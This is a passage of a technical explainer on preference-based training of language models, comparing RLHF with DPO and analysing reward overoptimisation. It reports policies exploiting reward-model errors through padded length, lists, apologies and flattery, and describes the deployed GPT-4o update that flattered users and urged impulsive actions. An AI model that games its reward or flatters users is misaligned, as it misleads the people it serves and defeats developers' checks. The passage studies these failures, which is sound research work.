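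Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with a maze. Judging a finished route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A language model's token probabilities are like those turns. A good first token leads to good complete responses, so its ideal probability depends on the total of $e^{r}$ over all the responses that begin with it, whereas a reward model only has to score the response it is given.

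Their argument then runs as follows:

1. For some tasks, the rule for judging responses is simpler than the rule for writing good ones.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones.
3. A limited set of comparisons therefore pins down a good judge more easily than a good policy.
4. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that is optimal for this simple judge, which excludes most of the policies that direct fitting has to consider.

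The second step answers the objection that the reward model and policy have almost the same number of parameters, because what matters is the difference in what they have to learn. The argument is also consistent with the data processing inequality, since the comparisons contain the same information on either route, but direct fitting uses it less well when data are limited. With unlimited comparisons, the advantage of a separate reward model should disappear. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this within their dataset, and infer that summarisation would need far more data for the two methods to perform equally.

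They also prove that the two-stage method gives the same policy as direct fitting restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The proof again assumes exact optimisation and a network that can represent the solution. Nobody knows a convenient way to restrict the search to those policies directly, so in their view the practical value of reinforcement learning is that it does so automatically.

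One experiment tested whether summaries are easier to judge than to write by varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This is good evidence that judging these summaries takes little capacity, but only indirect evidence that judging them is easier than writing them, because the experiment didn't measure how much capacity it takes to write good summaries.

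### Removing the gap

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging an output is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on two such tasks.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. Such short summaries require little planning, and a model that judges them well could nearly write them by scoring the candidates. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by only about 1 percentage point.

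In the other, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. A judge that sees only the post would have to know the reference summary to predict this score, and if it knew the summary, it could copy that summary. A round of online DPO gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

Both predictions came true, which is some evidence for the hypothesis, since Swamy and colleagues derived them from it before running these tests. But rival explanations lead to much the same predictions. Two-word summaries have far fewer variants, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and a policy's own errors have less text in which to build up. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model can't infer the wording of a reference summary it has never seen, so its labels on new samples were probably poor, and poor labels would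 make online training useless on almost any theory. Neither experiment varies the difficulty of judging while holding the judge's accuracy and the data's coverage fixed.

### A language model that can judge but not write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge the explanation more directly in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They prove that a policy's need to learn to write good responses, as well as recognise them, does not explain why its implicit reward ranks responses less accurately than a linear head on the same network.

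The reason is that an implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed since the reference model, and an improbable response can become several times more probable and still be improbable. Let δ be the margin by which every correct response outscores every incorrect one. Such a perfect judge can exist even if the policy's total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

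$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank every solution correctly and still solve the problem at most about seven times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can find a valid route in every network that has one. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a linear head. Yet the same model couldn't produce a single valid route, even for the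 networks in its training data.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact words. When training updates a linear head on one pair, the score of another response changes roughly in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

where each $h$ is the hidden state for a complete response. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the chosen response usually gains too. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the two responses use the same tokens. If the chosen summary reads "minor property damage", training raises the probability of "minor" at that point, which takes probability from alternatives such as "slight". A summary with the same meaning may then lose implicit reward.

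A small experiment shows how severe this can be. The researchers trained both kinds of judge to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four hand-written responses of each kind. Both judges ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the linear head was always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had reversed the implicit reward's ranking of the paraphrases.

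The pattern was less extreme on ordinary datasets. These are average accuracies for judges built from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
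| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head did better when the wording changed, but the implicit reward did better when judges trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The second result counts against any general claim that separate reward models generalise better. Razin and colleagues say that other factors are probably involved, but they do not explain it.

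### How far the two accounts conflict

Accounts conflict over why the separate reward model is more accurate. Swamy and colleagues attribute its advantage on held-out comparisons to a policy having to learn something more complex. The Hamiltonian-cycle result shows that an implicit reward can judge well without learning what a policy has to learn, so greater complexity isn't a sufficient explanation. The explanation that implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording has better support, because Razin and colleagues derived this sensitivity from the training update and then tested it by changing the wording.

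Razin and colleagues don't contradict Swamy and colleagues on why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. They say that a generation–verification gap may contribute to the difference, and suggest reliance on wording as another possible cause. Their experiment also illustrates the problem that Swamy and colleagues describe, since direct fitting produced a model that was excellent at judging routes but useless at writing them. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have done better, because if a policy never writes a valid route, there is nothing to reinforce, however good the judge is.

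The evidence that a separate reward model helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any single explanation of why it helps. The simple-judge hypothesis is consistent with most of the summarisation results, but sensitivity to wording, poor coverage and the value of fresh samples could each explain part of the gap, and all of these explanations could be true.

### How often the policy has to generate new text

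Swamy and colleagues sampled once per run. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they sampled from the latest policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real user requests, with responses scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and separately on mathematics problems, with answers checked by a program. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO updated the response-generating model every few training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. They also ran GRPO, which was fully online.

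| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO, every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks in which GPT-4 models judge the responses. Semi-online training came close to online training on most measures, and both beat offline training. On mathematics, updating the generating model only every 100 steps still gave 58.9%. Training with that interval was too unstable on the chat task, where 32 steps already made a full pass through the prompts.

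These results support fresh samples more strongly than Swamy and colleagues allow. The offline and online versions got their scores from the same source, so a reward model can't explain the difference between them. In mathematics, a program scored the responses instead of a learned reward, and fresh samples still helped. The offline version here resembles what Swamy and colleagues call online, since both use one batch of scored responses from the starting policy. Sampling again as the policy changed improved results further.

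The results are consistent with the data processing inequality. The reward model already existed and had its own training data, so each new batch of scored responses could add information that earlier batches lacked. Swamy and colleagues had ruled this out by fitting their reward model to the same comparisons they used for the policy.

Reinforcement learning as a training set-up can be separated from reinforcement learning as an algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO did about as well as GRPO, although it uses no policy gradient and trains on only two responses per prompt. They also tried a combined loss and found no substantial difference on mathematics. Reliable scoring of responses from a recent version of the policy seems to be what matters, and several losses can use those scores.

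However, Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly until they changed the optimiser's settings. Training with the reward model also tended to make responses longer, so they adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep. They tested only one starting model and used other language models to judge the chat results.

### Tests from 2026

Results in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) suggest that online DPO needs a good judge as well as fresh samples. The paper compares training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from a dedicated reward model and with labels from a fine-tuned "weak teacher". Both judges had about half a billion parameters and labelled fresh samples from the policy, but performance was much worse with the weak teacher. These samples differed markedly from the preferred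 responses in the offline data, which may be why a teacher suited to the offline data judged them badly.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared a separate preference model with DPO's implicit reward in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue data, and used a larger reward model in place of human labellers so that they knew the true preference probabilities. Iterative DPO, which alternates between sampling and training, beat offline DPO over three rounds. The preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same data, but it predicted the true probabilities and ranked newly generated responses more accurately than the implicit reward did.

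Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a policy could benefit from the better judge without generating anything. Their method, DP3O, fits a preference model to the offline data and uses its predicted probabilities as labels for the same pairs. With a single human label for a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards widens without limit. With a predicted probability $p$, the loss becomes

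$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the gap between the implicit rewards. As in fitting a reward model, the loss is lowest when the gap matches the probability. The preference model thus tells the policy how decisive each comparison should be, based on what it has learned from all the others. DP3O mixes these predictions with the original labels to limit the harm when the preference model is wrong.

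Zhang and colleagues report that DP3O beats other offline methods and performs about as well as iterative DPO, while cutting training time by about 42%. This is good evidence for learning a separate preference model and shows that such a model can help without reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence against the need for fresh samples, because three rounds of iterative DPO refresh the responses far less often than the best runs of Lanchantin and colleagues. Matching a policy that regenerates its data every few steps would be a harder test.

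A method that developers call offline may still include a separate judge. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes training a research agent, a model that searches for information over many steps, with offline DPO because online reinforcement learning would cost too much. The SFT model attempted each task several times, and a stronger language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. These scores yielded about 21,000 preference pairs. This approach omits the policy gradient and repeated sampling during training, but the training signal still comes from a separate model's scores of the SFT model's attempts.

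## What happens when the learned reward is wrong

A reward model mispredicts some human preferences, so a response can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. The worst overrating tends to occur on responses unlike any in the preference data, where no human comparison has corrected the score. Because the policy is free to move to any high-scoring response, training can lead it to produce these overrated ones.

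Suppose the policy has a fifth possible answer to "Name a large city in France": "What a lovely question! France has so many wonderful cities." It names no city, so its true reward is 0. The reference model gives it a probability of 0.001, which we subtract from the probability of "Berlin". The labellers never saw such an answer, but they tended to prefer friendly replies, and the reward model scores it 3.

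At the KL-penalised optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With β = 0.5, that product is 0.40 for the flattering answer and 5.55 for the other four combined, so the flattering answer gets about 7% of the probability. Halving β to 0.25 squares $e^{r/\beta}$ for every response. For the flattering answer, it rises from about 400 to about 163,000, and the answer's share of the probability rises to 81%.

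| Policy | Share of the flattering answer | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.9% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 7% | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 81% | 2.61 | 0.19 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | over 99.99% | 3.00 | below 0.01 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward peaks at about 0.89 near β = 0.6 and then falls sharply. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

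A real training run approaches this optimum slowly. The first exact update raises the logit of the flattering answer by only 0.002, compared with 0.13 for "Paris", and most groups of samples won't contain the flattering answer. Training can therefore improve the policy for some time before the mistake in the reward matters.

Overfitting is a different failure, which a developer can detect with held-out data because the model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same kind. A policy that has learned to flatter will also give flattering answers to new prompts, and the reward model will score them highly too. Held-out comparisons don't help much, because they come from the same source as the reward model's training data and contain few such answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest viewing overfitting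 as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the measure is the score on a finite sample.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracking overoptimisation requires accurate estimates of true quality at many points in training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and defined true quality as its score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked how its gold score changed.

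They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no parameters, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The second was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

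$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ take different values in the two formulas. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions against new results for values up to 60,000.

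Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks and slower declines. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size and $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so reward model size mainly affected the later decline.

More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments covered only those two sizes.

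Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. In a plot of gold score against proxy score, they looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise, and the true gain is a fixed fraction of the apparent gain:

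$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the noise in the proxy score has a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of the apparent gain is real. Optimizing harder still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in quality mostly to the proxy's rules failing outside its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

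### How far a simulated judge can stand in for people

One weakness of the experiment is that it uses a gold model in place of people. The gold model's errors may resemble the proxy's, since both are language models with the same architecture, and a proxy probably imitates another network more easily than it imitates people. If so, overoptimisation against real people could set in earlier than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' errors may be correlated, and that their experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

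*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defends the set-up on the grounds that a small proxy imitating a large gold model is in much the same position as a large reward model imitating people. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the shape of the curves, but not their numbers. The gold models also vary in quality. One built for *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of held-out human preferences, about as often as labellers in other projects agreed with one another. Even so, a model with that level of accuracy is a rough substitute for the truth.

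Some evidence for the rise and fall comes directly from human judgements. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, researchers trained policies with PPO under a range of KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, human approval of the summaries first rose and then fell. Most later measurements again use a simulated judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. They derive an upper limit on the average gain of any policy whose KL divergence stays within $K$:

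$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the average. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of useful comparisons, moving further from the reference model can't raise this limit.

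In their experiments, the peak gain rose linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, increased from 600 to 300,000. This fit explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but a fit to $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, the returns are small. The 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories and used the verdicts to train policies with online DPO. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model that agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. The reasoning judges matched the gold judge's verdicts more often on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the judges that answered immediately produced better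 policies in seven of eight matched settings.

With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. This fits the earlier finding that a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts how well it trains a policy. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain, because the gold judge was a model that answered immediately and may make the same errors as the judges that came out ahead. Raychev and colleagues report that a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

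Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used actual human ratings, of summaries, translations and stories. They reweighted a fixed pool of texts towards those with high proxy scores and predicted the average human rating from a smaller set of rated texts. For small values of the KL divergence $K$, they prove that the gain is approximately

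$$A\sqrt{K} + BK$$

where $A$ depends on how well the proxy's scores track the ratings, and a negative $B$ means that the gain is starting to level off. With $B$ negative, this is the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. The predictions beat simpler ones on held-out texts, but only for divergences up to 0.10, and picking the better of two samples already costs 0.19. These results support the early part of the curve and can't test whether quality later falls.

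### Length, lists and apologies

The most familiar fault is excessive length. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a summarisation policy on data in which preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Over the course of training, its summaries roughly doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the source.

A reward model can favor a feature even when the preference data shows no visible preference for it. In the same study, about 8% of answers in the preference data for a helpful assistant contained lists, with roughly equal shares among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning with several of the reward models, about half of the answers contained lists. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another research system, in which the reward model had learned to give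 high scores to responses containing apologies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

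OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said in an early assessment that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

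None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update based on the user results.

OpenAI doesn't say how it turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. Each rating applies to one existing answer, so scoring new answers presumably required a model that predicts ratings. In the French-city example, the reward model overrated the flattering answer because nobody had judged anything like it. Here, by contrast, people may really have preferred the agreeable answers, at least when they rated them, so a perfectly accurate model of their ratings would also have favored those answers. Gao and colleagues' experiment left out this problem, and collecting more of the same feedback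 wouldn't fix it.

### Goblins in 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors, and kept growing in later models. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

OpenAI unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures through the reward meant to encourage its Nerdy personality. It compared training outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and the outputs with creatures scored higher on that reward in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward was a trained network. The habit developed gradually, without the sudden drop in evaluation scores that exposes some other faults.

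The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Training applied the reward only under that personality, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI then found many such words in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a model writes a rewarded quirk, developers reuse its outputs as demonstrations, and the next model repeats the quirk more readily. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Removing a faulty reward therefore doesn't remove the behavior it has already taught, and SFT can transfer that behavior to later models.

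### Penalising distance, and when that fails

The KL penalty is the standard protection. In the example above, β = 0.5 holds the flattering answer to 7% while still raising the true reward, and β = 1 holds it below 1%. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it discourages a good change as much as an equally large bad one.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Runs with the penalty followed the same curve and stopped sooner, much as if training had ended early. The researchers warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings.

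Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case where the penalty fails completely. A distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the policy behaves exactly like the reference model except that, with probability $10/t$, it writes a response with reward $t$. This raises the expected reward by about 10. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

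| Extreme reward $t$ | How often the policy uses it | KL cost if the original probability was $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the penalty for departing from the reference model shrinks towards zero while the gain in learned reward stays at 10. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while remaining almost identical to the reference model. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy will be no better than the reference model in true quality. Changing β makes no difference, because the total $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is infinite for every β.

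Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This result is hard to reconcile with the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues measured, probably because of the independence assumption. Errors that grow with length or flattery aren't independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that the assumption seems to fail in practice.

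They also examined two public reward models. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, one reward model's scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So this failure looks unlikely with reward models of that kind, and a developer can rule it out by capping the reward. A cap doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation, since the flattering answer in the French-city example needed a score of only 3.

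### Stopping early

Early stopping works only if the developer knows when to stop, and the learned reward doesn't show this because it keeps rising. In the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, stopping at the peak would have avoided the fall, but they needed the gold judge to find the peak. A developer without one has to pay people to compare outputs from several stages of training. Those comparisons may also miss the problem, since the people who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it.

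An easier way to detect errors in the learned reward is to score the policy with a second reward model. If the policy's score keeps rising under the reward model used in training but stalls under the second, the gains are probably spurious. This works only if the two models make different mistakes, which is also the main difficulty with the next remedy.

### Combining reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking their average or median. If only one model overrates a strange response, the combined score stays low.

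Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then fitted each one to the preference data five times. The resulting 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the top score to different responses more than half the time. Reinforcement learning against one of them increased the disagreement.

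The ensembles helped, particularly when their members came from different pretraining runs. When the researchers chose the best of several summaries, these were the shares that beat the SFT model's output, as judged by a larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | 90.0% |

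The doubled summaries and the lists described earlier still appeared with an ensemble, as they did with its individual members. When the reward measured factual consistency, the policy learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers, and this too happened with every member. The members had all learned from the same comparisons and generalized from them in the same way, so the ensemble had no disagreement to detect. Ensembles therefore help with errors that come from chance in training, but they give little protection against a bias in the data or one shared by the whole family of models. They also multiply the compute needed, especially if each member needs its own pretraining.

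### New labels for new responses

A more direct remedy is to ask people to compare the policy's current responses and refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. If labellers choose "Paris" over the flattering answer a few times, the flattering answer's score will fall.

Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and refits the reward model before each one. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by

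$$b\, d \log k$$

Using two stages instead of one adds $0.69\,bd$, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. These figures come from a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not from an experiment. Adding stages also leaves the $a$ term unchanged, so refitting wouldn't recover the part of the gain lost to random noise.

In the previous section, training on fresh responses beat training on old ones, but fresh responses alone don't correct the judge. In the runs by Raychev and colleagues, the policy wrote new stories at every step, a frozen judge compared them, and quality still fell. Fresh responses help while the judge compares them correctly, but once it doesn't, they give the policy more chances to find its errors. New human labels correct those errors if the labellers can recognise them, so they are probably the most effective of these remedies for mistakes on unfamiliar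 responses. They do little for sycophancy if the labellers themselves prefer agreement.

### Direct fitting overoptimises too

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, still overoptimize on Reddit summaries. They used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, seven values of β for each, and GPT-4 as the judge.

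Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a weak penalty, they often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one, was the least affected, and at the largest model size it showed little or no decline.

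The policy in these experiments never generated text during training, so it can't have searched for responses that a judge overrates. The likelier cause is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. The example with only "Paris" and "Berlin" showed that the DPO loss can stay the same while nearly all the probability moves to answers that no comparison covers. Simple features then determine what the comparisons don't, and the weaker models relied more on length in particular. A correction for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline. Direct fitting therefore avoids the need for a reward model but is still subject to Goodhart's law.

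### One score for people who disagree

The discussion so far assumes a single true reward. But people may want different things, and none of these remedies addresses that problem, which would remain even with unlimited honest comparisons.

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the reference model gives both the same probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 favours A by about 3,300 to 1 ($1.5^{20}$). The 40% who prefer B would almost never get it, whereas cross-entropy training on answers written by the same people would keep the split near 60 to 40.

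Some patterns of disagreement don't fit any set of scores. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent between them.

Some disagreement between labellers is carelessness, which averaging properly removes, but the comparisons alone don't show whether a labeller misread a summary or wanted a different kind of summary. The answer most people prefer can also be defended as a sensible default, since a chatbot has to answer somehow. But OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the episode, that one default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

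A better reply is to let the score depend on who is asking. The prompt $x$ can include a description of the user or a chosen personality, so the reward model can score the same answer differently for different people. This requires comparisons from each group, and the goblin case suggests that training for one personality can change the others. It may also make sycophancy worse, because a reward model fitted closely to one person's approval gives higher scores to answers that match what that person already believes.

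Developers can also score qualities such as accuracy, safety and user approval separately, then combine the scores in a weighted sum. This makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. Comparisons can show how many people prefer each answer, but not how much a minority's strong objection should count against a majority's mild preference.

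## Tasks where the correct answer can be checked

A learned reward is easiest to defend for essays and advice, where nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, so it seems natural to train the model by minimising the difference between its answer and the correct one, which would apparently make both the learned reward and reinforcement learning unnecessary.

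The correct answer is only the last part of a good response. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the dataset gives only the answer, 408. Language models do better on such problems when they write out their reasoning first. A good response might split 24 into 20 and 4 and add 340 to 68, or work out 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17. The dataset contains neither response, so the model has no reasoning to copy. Cross-entropy training on "408" alone would teach the model to answer immediately, which is less reliable.

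A developer could pay people to write worked solutions and use those for SFT. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried SFT on the worked solutions in a mathematics dataset. This improved the model, but generally by less than reinforcement learning did.

### What minimising the error would involve

Split the response into the reasoning, $c$, and the final answer, $a$. The probability of reaching the correct answer $a^*$ is then a sum over every piece of reasoning the policy might write:

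$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

Suppose the policy writes out its working 60% of the time and is right in 90% of those cases. The other 40% of the time, it answers immediately and is right in 20% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If the policy has a total probability of 0.62 of giving a response that ends in the correct answer, 408, the obvious error to minimise is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log 0.62 = 0.48. Alternatively, each sampled response can get a reward of 1 if it ends in 408 and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected reward 0.62. Tang and colleagues prove that the two objectives have the same optimal policy, because a logarithm rises whenever its argument does. For a single problem, the gradient of the logarithm is the gradient of the expected reward divided by 0.62, so the two point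 in the same direction. Over a whole dataset, the logarithm gives more weight to problems that the policy rarely solves. It multiplies the gradient by 1.6 on this problem, but by 100 on a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time.

One can define an error against the known answer, and minimising it gives the same solution as maximising the expected reward. Computing this error exactly requires a sum over too many possible pieces of reasoning, so the program has to sample. Samples give an unbiased estimate of the expected reward, but the error uses its logarithm, and the logarithm of a noisy estimate is too low on average. For example, if the logarithm from one sample of reasoning is −0.11 in 60% of cases and −1.61 in the other 40%, it averages −0.71, while the true value is −0.48.

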